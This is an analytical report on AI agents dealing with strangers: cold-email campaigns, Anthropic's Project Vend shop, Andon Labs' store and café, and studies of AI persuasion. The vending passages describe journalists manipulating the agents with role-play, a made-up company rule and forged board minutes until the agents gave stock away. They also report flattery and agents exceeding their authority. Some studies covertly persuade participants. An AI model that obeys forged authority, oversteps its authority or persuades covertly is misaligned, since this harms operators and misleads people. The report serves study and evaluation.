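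Even an interested recipient has limited patience for these emails. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, estimated that he got about 40 in a week from agents on iLands, a platform where agents try to earn money to cover their own running costs. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that nearly all of them began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most then asked for money in some way. The founder of iLands apologised to him and added an unsubscribe link. Shevlin's reaction to an early, unusual email is a poor guide to how anyone would react to their fortieth email from an agent.

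People interested in a subject don't always agree to a request about it, either. An iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, of Queensland University of Technology, for data on potentially fraudulent research papers. It said that it was an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Another agent, which had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), Schneier wrote that he was not surprised to be chosen, since humans also write to him with random security problems.

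### An agent that counted its emails

Most of these stories don't include the number of emails sent, but that number is known for ColonistOne, an agent run by the English software developer Jack Parnell. Parnell had set it up to market a social network for AI agents, but he let it write to whomever it liked. Between June and early September 2026 it sent 2,150 cold emails, about 50 of them to journalists and almost all the rest to researchers. It described a problem in its own work to each researcher, then asked whether it had merely rediscovered something known in their field and what it should read. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, about 60 researchers replied, a rate of just under 3 per cent.

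Some researchers replied angrily, some told the agent not to write again, and some tried to break it. By the agent's account, others answered its questions in detail. The reply rate is based on emails sent, so the share of people who answered after an email reached them could be higher. Parnell and the agent supplied all the figures, and the system deletes the agent's detailed session logs after 30 days.

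This result is still more useful than another striking email. It suggests that some experts will answer an agent's questions about their own subject, even when it says it is an AI, but that the great majority will not. ColonistOne only asked for advice. An agent that asked for money or an evening's work might do worse, and people outside research might answer more or less often than academics.

A stranger's response can depend on when an agent identifies itself. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a message from "Elif" about a tool for sorting proposed changes to software, a subject he had written about. He replied, and learned only afterwards that Elif was an AI. He kept talking because he found the exchange more useful than most sales emails from humans, and he asked Elif to get back in touch in a few weeks. This was a success with someone who had no apparent tie to the project,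 but Danjou made the harder decision, to answer a stranger at all, before he knew Elif was an AI. The tool had no customers, and he noted that Elif might have emailed 500 people that day.

Jonas Kgomo, another recipient of an agent's sales pitch, likewise points out in *When the Senders Are Machines* that such examples don't show how many people the agents contacted or how many welcomed the contact. Finding out would require delivery records covering a defined period. People are also more likely to write about an email that impressed or infuriated them than about one they deleted, so published reactions will tend to be stronger than typical ones.

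### The time of people who never agreed

Willison objected to the kindness emails because they took up the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. He thought the operators had missed the point in November when they focused on the false claims in the earlier emails. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he argued, but the operators should not have let them write to strangers without a human checking each message. He believed a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

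Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet had to deal with the problem. The team wanted to know how well agents could run a shop or organise an event, and the agents needed to contact the outside world to do that. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. But he said that, in retrospect, the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty.

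He is probably right about the time. If 157 people had each spent a minute on an email, the total would have been about two and a half hours. But this does not address Willison's objection that someone should have decided whether to use that time. Small demands on people's time also add up when many operators reason the same way, as Sebo's inbox shows.

Binksmith said that another reason for the ban, besides Pike's anger, was that other people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The team had by then watched its agents deal with viewers, donors and guests for more than eight months, but this had not prepared it for how people outside those groups would respond. The reactions it saw were probably harsher than average, since contented recipients had little reason to speak up, but the team had still failed to anticipate them.

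Human review would address much of Willison's objection, but it changes what a trial measures. A reviewer who blocks an agent's worst emails is helping it, even without writing anything, so the replies depend on the reviewer's judgement as well as the agent's. The operators' approval rule has this effect. To judge the agent alone, readers would also need to see the messages the operators rejected.

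## A shop run by an AI, with staff and outsiders as customers

People have little reason to answer an unrequested email, but a shop sells things they may want anyway. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents can run real businesses. The customers worked for Anthropic, so they had about as close a tie to the model as anyone could, but they did not treat it leniently.

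### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, covers about a month of trading. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did most of the useful work in the Village's first fundraiser. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and replied to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

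Andon Labs did the physical work and charged Claudius by the hour. It also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. So although the customers were real, no outside supplier had to decide whether to do business with an AI.

Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal objects too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Employees also talked it into issuing discount codes, which many other customers then used to argue their own prices down. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced that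 it would end the codes, but it brought them back within days.

Anthropic calls its employees "not entirely typical customers", because they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was less firm about money. Anthropic suspects Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Its employees are presumably more likely than most shoppers to know about this weakness and to enjoy exploiting it.

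Ordinary customers would still have run into some of the failures. For a time, Claudius told people to send their payments to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

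That last customer was very generous, and others helped too. One employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius started a service to do this. Staff at a typical office would probably have haggled less, but they might also have given less free advice and been less interested in tungsten.

### Customers who tired of the game

By December 2025 the business was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, could see what it had paid for each item, and also had machines in New York and London. Anthropic made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most effective changes.

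Claudius also got a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Cash.

Another reason for the improvement was that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Even an agent that had not improved would probably have lost less money once people stopped asking for free cubes, so it is hard to treat the rising profits as a measure of the agent's progress. The models, tools and instructions also changed over the same months, and Anthropic says there was no clear break between the two phases.

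Anthropic reports that Claudius had become much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales with people who dealt in good faith, but that people who set out to trick it could still do so. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law against such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to explain that it had no authority to employ anyone.

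In both cases, an insider stepped in before the mistake did any harm. Members of the public might never have proposed an onion contract, but they also might not have known the law.

### Nearly 70 journalists

As its own staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic looked for people who had not yet had the chance and offered a vending machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The Journal's Joanna Stern accepted in mid-November and described the next three weeks in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The journalists had no apparent tie to Anthropic but had agreed to take part, so they were recruited strangers, though they received only snacks in return.

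Stern stocked the machine herself and logged its contents. It had no sensors or locks and relied on people's honesty.

The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claudius followed the rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius to stop charging because it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

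By then it had lost more than $1,000. The article's full headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

After a week the second version arrived, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Cash in charge. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long produced a document meant to prove that the business was a company whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff, along with fake notes of a board meeting at which the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Cash discussed the decision with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

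### The same agent with different customers

Anthropic had tried both set-ups on its own staff first, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Anthropic's staff | The Journal's journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no AI boss | Lost money over about a month | More than $1,000 in the red within about a week |
| Newer Claude models with an AI boss | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared | Held its prices for a while, then gave everything away |

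The newer version did better with both groups, at least at first. But much the same agent that made money at Anthropic gave away its stock at the Journal, and the most obvious difference is what the customers wanted. Many of Anthropic's employees had been testing Claudius for months and were tired of it. The journalists were new to it, Anthropic had invited them to find its faults, and a spectacular failure would make a better article than a success.

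The number of people may have mattered as well. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have broken down because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. As messages accumulate, a model can lose track of its goals. If that is right, 70 polite customers might also have caused problems, though they probably would not have ended up with a free PlayStation.

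Weak safeguards made the journalists' work easier. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers to Claude's users. The company added no new defences against manipulation in either phase. A business that let an agent handle its money would presumably want more protection.

Graham was delighted with the result and called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" (people who attack a system to find its flaws) he had seen. Anthropic wanted failures, because each one gave it something to fix. People who are asked to find faults will report more of them. This experimenter effect probably made Claudius look worse in both places than it would have looked to people who just wanted a drink.

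The journalists had no tie to the builders and did more damage than the staff, so such a tie doesn't explain why these customers were difficult. They wanted to test the agent, and they had plenty of time and an audience of amused colleagues. Knowing how language models fail must help, but Long succeeded by using forged minutes and a knowledge of boardroom coups.

A shop serving the public would not necessarily be safe, because one customer can ruin it for everyone. In a persuasion trial, a person who won't change their mind lowers the average slightly, whereas Barry's invented rule made everything free for the whole newsroom. If one customer in 1,000 is as determined as he was, and 50 people come in each day, such a customer will come in about every three weeks on average. Two good weeks with other customers would not show how the shop would handle that one.

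### A shop open to passers-by

In June, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that AI would take zero years to replace the people who run a vending machine operation and two years to replace those who run something like Walmart. This is a developer's claim, and an office vending machine has an advantage over most shops because its customers walk past it every day and know it is there. By then Andon Labs was also trying something harder than a vending machine.

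Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street, an expensive shopping street in San Francisco. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a debit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna found painters, hired staff and stocked the shop with games, books and far too many candles.

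A passer-by could easily walk in without knowing that an AI was in charge. The shop had no sign and nothing in its windows, and *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) described the inside as looking like any other boutique. Buying something without finding out was much harder. The founders had left off price tags to make people talk to Luna, so customers had to pick up a telephone receiver and ask it what each item cost.

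Other customers came because of the AI. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna acknowledged that curiosity brought in some customers but would not sustain a three-year lease. The Times met a couple from Sydney who had used AI to help plan their trip and planned to take their first driverless taxi that afternoon. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the revenue would come from tourists like these. These customers had no involvement in the project, but they were partly self-selected by their interest in AI.

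The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg article in Accounting Today, reports Luna's estimate that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to break even. In September, a reporter for the local news site SFGATE visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nobody else there. The reporter also found that only $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes that account and one from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which spoke to a clerk about an hour into his shift. Two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

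These losses are a poor measure of whether the public will buy from an AI. SFGATE's reporter wanted a soft drink called Olipop, and Luna replied that it did not sell lollipops. The clerk at the counter could have sold him the drink at once, but the rules of the experiment did not allow it. Other visitors may not have wanted a $28 mug. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that the founders were trying to find out what Luna could and could not handle, rather than to profit from retail, so they could accept inconveniencing customers.

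Luna also had helpers. Andon Labs still approved significant purchases, according to Moneywise, and its staff dealt with problems such as how to pay workers for shifts Luna had cancelled. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder before the dismissal. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

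### Coffee in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and an agent called Mona as manager. Customers could find out who was in charge by ringing Mona from a telephone in the café or by looking at the "Hall of Shame" shelf, where the baristas displayed its strangest orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

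Reports of the shop's first weeks varied with what the writer counted. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cited Associated Press figures showing that the shop had made $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Any boom was short. While Mona ran on Google's Gemini, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. If those figures are comparable with the ones for the first month or so, that period brought in over 60 per cent of the café's takings under Gemini. Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered more cautiously. By November, the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still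 can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

Ten sales a day is a count of what people did, which most demonstrations don't provide, but it is not a response rate. There are no usable figures for how many people passed either business, how many went in or how many already knew about the AI. There is also no similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison.

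The café's decline could be due to fading novelty or to a lack of food. In *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet Kenh14, a barista says that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and that people who came in for lunch walked out. They would probably have done the same if a human manager had stopped ordering the food.

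## Paid strangers who talk to a persuasive AI

Persuasion researchers include the kind of comparison in their trials that the Stockholm café lacked. They recruit people from an online panel, whose members have signed up to take surveys for pay, and a computer randomly assigns some of them to talk to a persuasive AI and the rest not to. Because the participants are recruited strangers, neither ties to the builders nor friendly helpers can explain the results.

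### How a panel experiment works

Each participant first rates how far they agree with a statement, for example that the UK should keep the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, an AI then tries to change their opinion. People in the control group get no such attempt. In many of these experiments they also chat with an AI, but about something like recycling. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

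effect = average rating afterwards in the treatment group − average rating afterwards in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 63, and the control group ends at 51. The effect is 12 points rather than 13, because the control group moved 1 point when nobody was trying to persuade them.

Random assignment balances the two groups. If the panel is full of AI enthusiasts, roughly the same share of them will end up in each group, so they can't create the gap by themselves. But random assignment doesn't make the panel resemble the public, and it doesn't remove demand effects. Someone who has just spent ten minutes reading arguments for the monarchy can guess which answer the researchers want, while someone who chatted about recycling can't.

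Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design on 76,977 UK adults, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Kobi Hackenburg works at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Science* published the work (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025).

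Conversation persuaded people more than a single 200-word message did. The gain was 2.9 points (41 per cent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 per cent) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect.

Participants got a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers infer that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. That seems right, and it means pay doesn't explain all of the attention these systems get. But the participants had already agreed to do a paid task, so their behaviour doesn't show how many would have started the conversation without one.

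### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had a financial stake in succeeding. It reports four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

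The first three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to legalise assisted dying or raise the pension age. As each participant arrived, the platform matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something non-political. The pair then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

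| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers picked at random | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from an earlier tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | As before, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
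| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders were selected for skill and paid more if they did well. The second group were the best performers in a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change the minds of 2,634 others. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. Both groups earned a further bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. This bonus averaged over £8 per conversation.

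Adding the last two columns gives the AI an effect of roughly 13 or 14 points against every group. In the first two experiments, 275 different people argued against it, and the researchers estimated that the best of them reached 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

Coaching barely helped the returning debaters. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards they used 54 per cent more checkable facts per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

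The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and pace. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken around 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI persuaders, those who made more such claims also changed opinions more.

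This explanation makes the result harder to apply to uninvolved people. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words. A participant paid about £12 an hour has a reason to read them, but someone who gets an unexpected message may stop reading after the first paragraph. The AI would then lose the advantage that put it ahead of the debaters. It would still be persuasive, since the slow version moved people about as far as a coached debater did.

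The platform may also have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. Nobody could paste text, which kept out AI-written arguments, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been quicker if they could have pasted in prepared answers. They also think the AI's lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts.

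In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, about ten months after a typical conversation in the first two experiments and five months after one in the third. Most of the effects had faded substantially by then, for both human and AI persuaders. The revised paper, which includes this follow-up, limits its main conclusion to text-based conversation.

The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and five of the eight authors work there. The institute does not sell AI models, but because it was set up to study the risks of AI, it might still have an interest in finding that those risks are real. Preregistration makes it harder for such an interest to shape the main results, but the researchers did not preregister the September follow-up.

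### A pound to give away

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 per donor. The canvassers discussed the charity with some participants in typed messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with others. Each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus from the study.

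The money therefore came from the study. Participants gave up a small payment they had just received, which is a real sacrifice but an easier one than paying by bank card.

In the June version of the paper, people who had talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these figures. That ratio is uncertain because the margin of error for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence between the two is better established, with a margin from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

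These sums are far too small to predict what a fundraiser would earn. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and raised six pence more than a conversation about something else.

The canvassers also couldn't use many of their usual skills. A street fundraiser has to get passers-by to stop, and may do it with a smile or a joke. In the experiment, people had already agreed to talk, and they couldn't see or hear the canvasser. The experiment shows that Claude was better than the canvassers under those conditions.

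The researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect on donations. This would matter more than the initial 17 pence to a charity that depends on monthly gifts.

### From agreeing to signing

Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so an AI might change many opinions without changing what anyone does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* by asking people to sign real petitions. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and facial recognition.

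Participants counted as having signed only if they said yes, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button. They could stop at any point. The researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, and explained the study to participants afterwards.

The first experiment had six outcomes, of which two were attitudes: support for the petition and support for the organisation behind it. The other four were actions, and the AI increased all of them relative to a neutral conversation:

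- **Signing the petition** rose by 12.8 percentage points.
- **Keeping a donation with the petition's organisation**, when participants could switch it to another charity, rose by 11.3 points.
- **Giving away part of a study bonus** rose by 4.9 per cent of the bonus, or about 8 pence.
- **Clicking a screen up to 100 times** to earn money for the organisation rose by 2.3 clicks. This result depended partly on one petition about child poverty and lost statistical significance without it.

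In the second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points and support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift. The researchers had changed two of the petitions and most of the AI's instructions since the first experiment, so the higher signing figure doesn't mean that the same approach had become more effective.

The effects on attitudes barely predicted the effects on actions. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the ones that raised support most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

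Eight and fifteen data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a fairly strong link. The ranking of the strategies is more informative. Giving people facts about the issue changed their attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixed strategy that let the AI choose among all the techniques increased signing by 23.7 points.

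In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who had. If this holds up, AI agents running events and fundraisers, which need people to attend or donate, would get the most action from sympathisers. Members of the public who care less about the cause would probably do less, even after an equally good conversation. However, the sympathy in these experiments was for the petition, and followers of the AI Village may care more about the agents than about the charity.

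The researchers also reviewed other experiments on petition signing, including field studies of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The effects in their own experiments were similar in size and often larger, although the studies they reviewed varied widely. This is a reason to take the panel results seriously as estimates of the effect a conversation can have. The paper lists no funder. Four of its five authors list the AI Security Institute among their affiliations, and the institute's review board approved the experiments.

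### A chatbot against a web page

These effects were measured against control groups, most of which got no persuasion about the issue. Sharath Chandra Guntuku of the University of Pennsylvania thinks this makes it too easy for a chatbot to look good, so his team compared one with the written material that health agencies already publish. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,300 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

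The team randomly assigned the parents to talk to a chatbot, read official material or receive nothing. The conversation and the reading each had to last at least three minutes. Parents then said how likely they were to have their child vaccinated, and again after 15 and 45 days.

The chatbot worked better than giving parents nothing but no better than the written material, even though parents spent longer with it. After 45 days, parents who had read the material had stronger intentions to vaccinate than either of the other groups. Neither approach increased the share of parents who said their child had received the vaccine by then. The team suggests that 45 days may have been too short, and that a change of mind doesn't give a parent more time, money or access to a doctor.

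Neil Sehgal and his co-authors published these results in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 June 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*. The University of Pennsylvania and the US National Institutes of Health funded the work.

An earlier trial in China had more encouraging results. Parents who had access to a chatbot for two weeks were more likely to have their daughters vaccinated or to book an appointment. But the comparison group received nothing, so ordinary leaflets might have done as well, as Penn Engineering points out. Similarly, nobody knows how much the Village's fundraisers would have raised from a plain appeal to the same followers, with a link and no agents.

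The HPV result is compatible with the finding that conversation persuades people more than a 200-word message on political issues. The subject was different, and an official health page has professional writers and a known institution behind it. The three-minute minimum may also have helped the page. Sehgal wondered whether hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on it, since a chatbot is more interactive. If most people close the page after 20 seconds but keep talking to the chatbot, the chatbot could do better in ordinary life than it did in the trial. Guaranteed attention can therefore make both methods look more effective and also change which one works better.

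### What consent and pay leave in place

Panel participants know that they are in a study. In the expert comparison, many were also familiar with the procedure, because they could come back for further conversations on other issues. The average participant had 2.7 of them. The researchers found that repeated participation didn't change their results.

A demand effect could inflate the AI's 13- or 14-point lead over the control group, but it is a less likely explanation for the AI's lead over the debaters. Participants in the AI and debater groups had all just heard one side of an argument and could guess the study's purpose equally well, and no one had told them which partner was the AI. They may still have suspected, since they rated the slowed-down AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one.

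The AI's task may also have been easier because participants didn't know it was an AI, whereas an honest agent in real use has to say what it is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that labelling a message as AI-made doesn't make it less persuasive, but that finding applies to people who have read the message. A label could also affect whether people answer at all, which an experiment with assigned conversations can't measure.

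People can become warier with practice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. They warned participants that their chat partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. The partner pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders also earned money for success. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9 per cent of the time.

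Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each question after that. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had seen through one such attempt, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Seeing through a human's attempt made almost no difference to how often they followed the human. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans from the first experiment. Wrong answers cost participants money, which gave them a reason to be careful that participants in the political experiments lacked.

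The biggest difference from cold outreach is that someone else has already recruited the participants. The expert comparison excluded people who dropped out before the conversation began or failed a check on whether they were engaging with it. That makes sense for a study of a conversation's effect, because people who never had one can't show it. An evaluation of an agent that writes to strangers has to include the people who never start a conversation or don't engage with it.

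In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that paying people provides "a degree of captive attention" that ordinary encounters may lack. They suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all, since the choice of strategy made relatively little difference. They claim only that if someone can get people to talk to one of these models for less than ten minutes, the conversation could affect what they do.

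The design suits that claim. It can compare an AI with a champion debater on the same question, using thousands of similar people, which no campaign could arrange. The AI's lead also held across age groups, political views and most of the other divisions the researchers tried. If people who join panels differ from everyone else only in those respects, the lead should carry over to others who have the same conversation. But panel members may also be more willing to read what a stranger writes, and the study can't test whether that matters because the panel includes nobody who is unwilling.

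In the canvasser experiment, the AI moved people by about 12.8 points and the canvassers by 6.9. If canvassers could get almost twice as large a share of the people they approached to talk, the two would have the same average effect across everyone approached, assuming that those who talked responded as the panel did. An AI can compensate by approaching many more people, because its conversations cost little. But it has to find them first, and GPT-5.4, one of the models in the expert comparison, struggled to gain Twitter followers for the Village's fundraiser.

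## Eight weeks of a persuasive chatbot in ordinary use

In the panel experiments, someone had arranged the conversation with the AI in advance. In ordinary use, people open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal, and it can argue about economic policy only if the subject comes up. On 26 November 2026, the political scientist Joshua Kalla posted an experiment that measured how much of the persuasive effect remains under those conditions.

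*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered eight-week experiment with 3,160 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group got a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second got an unmodified chatbot. The third got an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

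The first chatbot argued against whatever a person already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. The second group was essential for comparison because people who give an extreme answer in one survey often give a milder one in the next, even if nobody has argued with them in between. Without that group, this change would have looked like persuasion.

### One conversation did more than eight weeks

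Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If 100 people whose views followed a bell curve lined up from the policy's strongest opponent to its strongest supporter, a shift of 0.36 would move the person in the middle past about 14 others, and a shift of 0.034 would move that person past about one.

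Dividing the two figures gives

0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 10.6

so the open conversation had more than ten times the effect. Kalla also expresses the results as changes on a yes-or-no question about the policy, where they come to 1 and 21 percentage points. That looks like a ratio of 21, and rounding alone can't account for the difference. But a yes-or-no question registers only the people who cross from one answer to the other, so the result depends on how many of them were close to switching. The gap is very large on both measures, but it has no single exact size.

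The abstract gives no confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true effects probably lie. The number of participants allows a rough estimate. If the three groups were equal and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.085

standard deviations in either direction. The effect of the covert chatbot could then be anything from about −0.05 to 0.12. Taking account of each person's first answer would narrow that range, and dropout would widen it. On this estimate, the covert chatbot may have persuaded nobody at all. But even 0.12 is only a third of what one open conversation achieved, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

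Dropout could also have biased the result. The abstract doesn't include the number of people who left, and eight weeks is a long time to keep using a chatbot that disagrees with you. If the people it irritated most quit and skipped the final survey, the result would overstate how persuasive the chatbot was.

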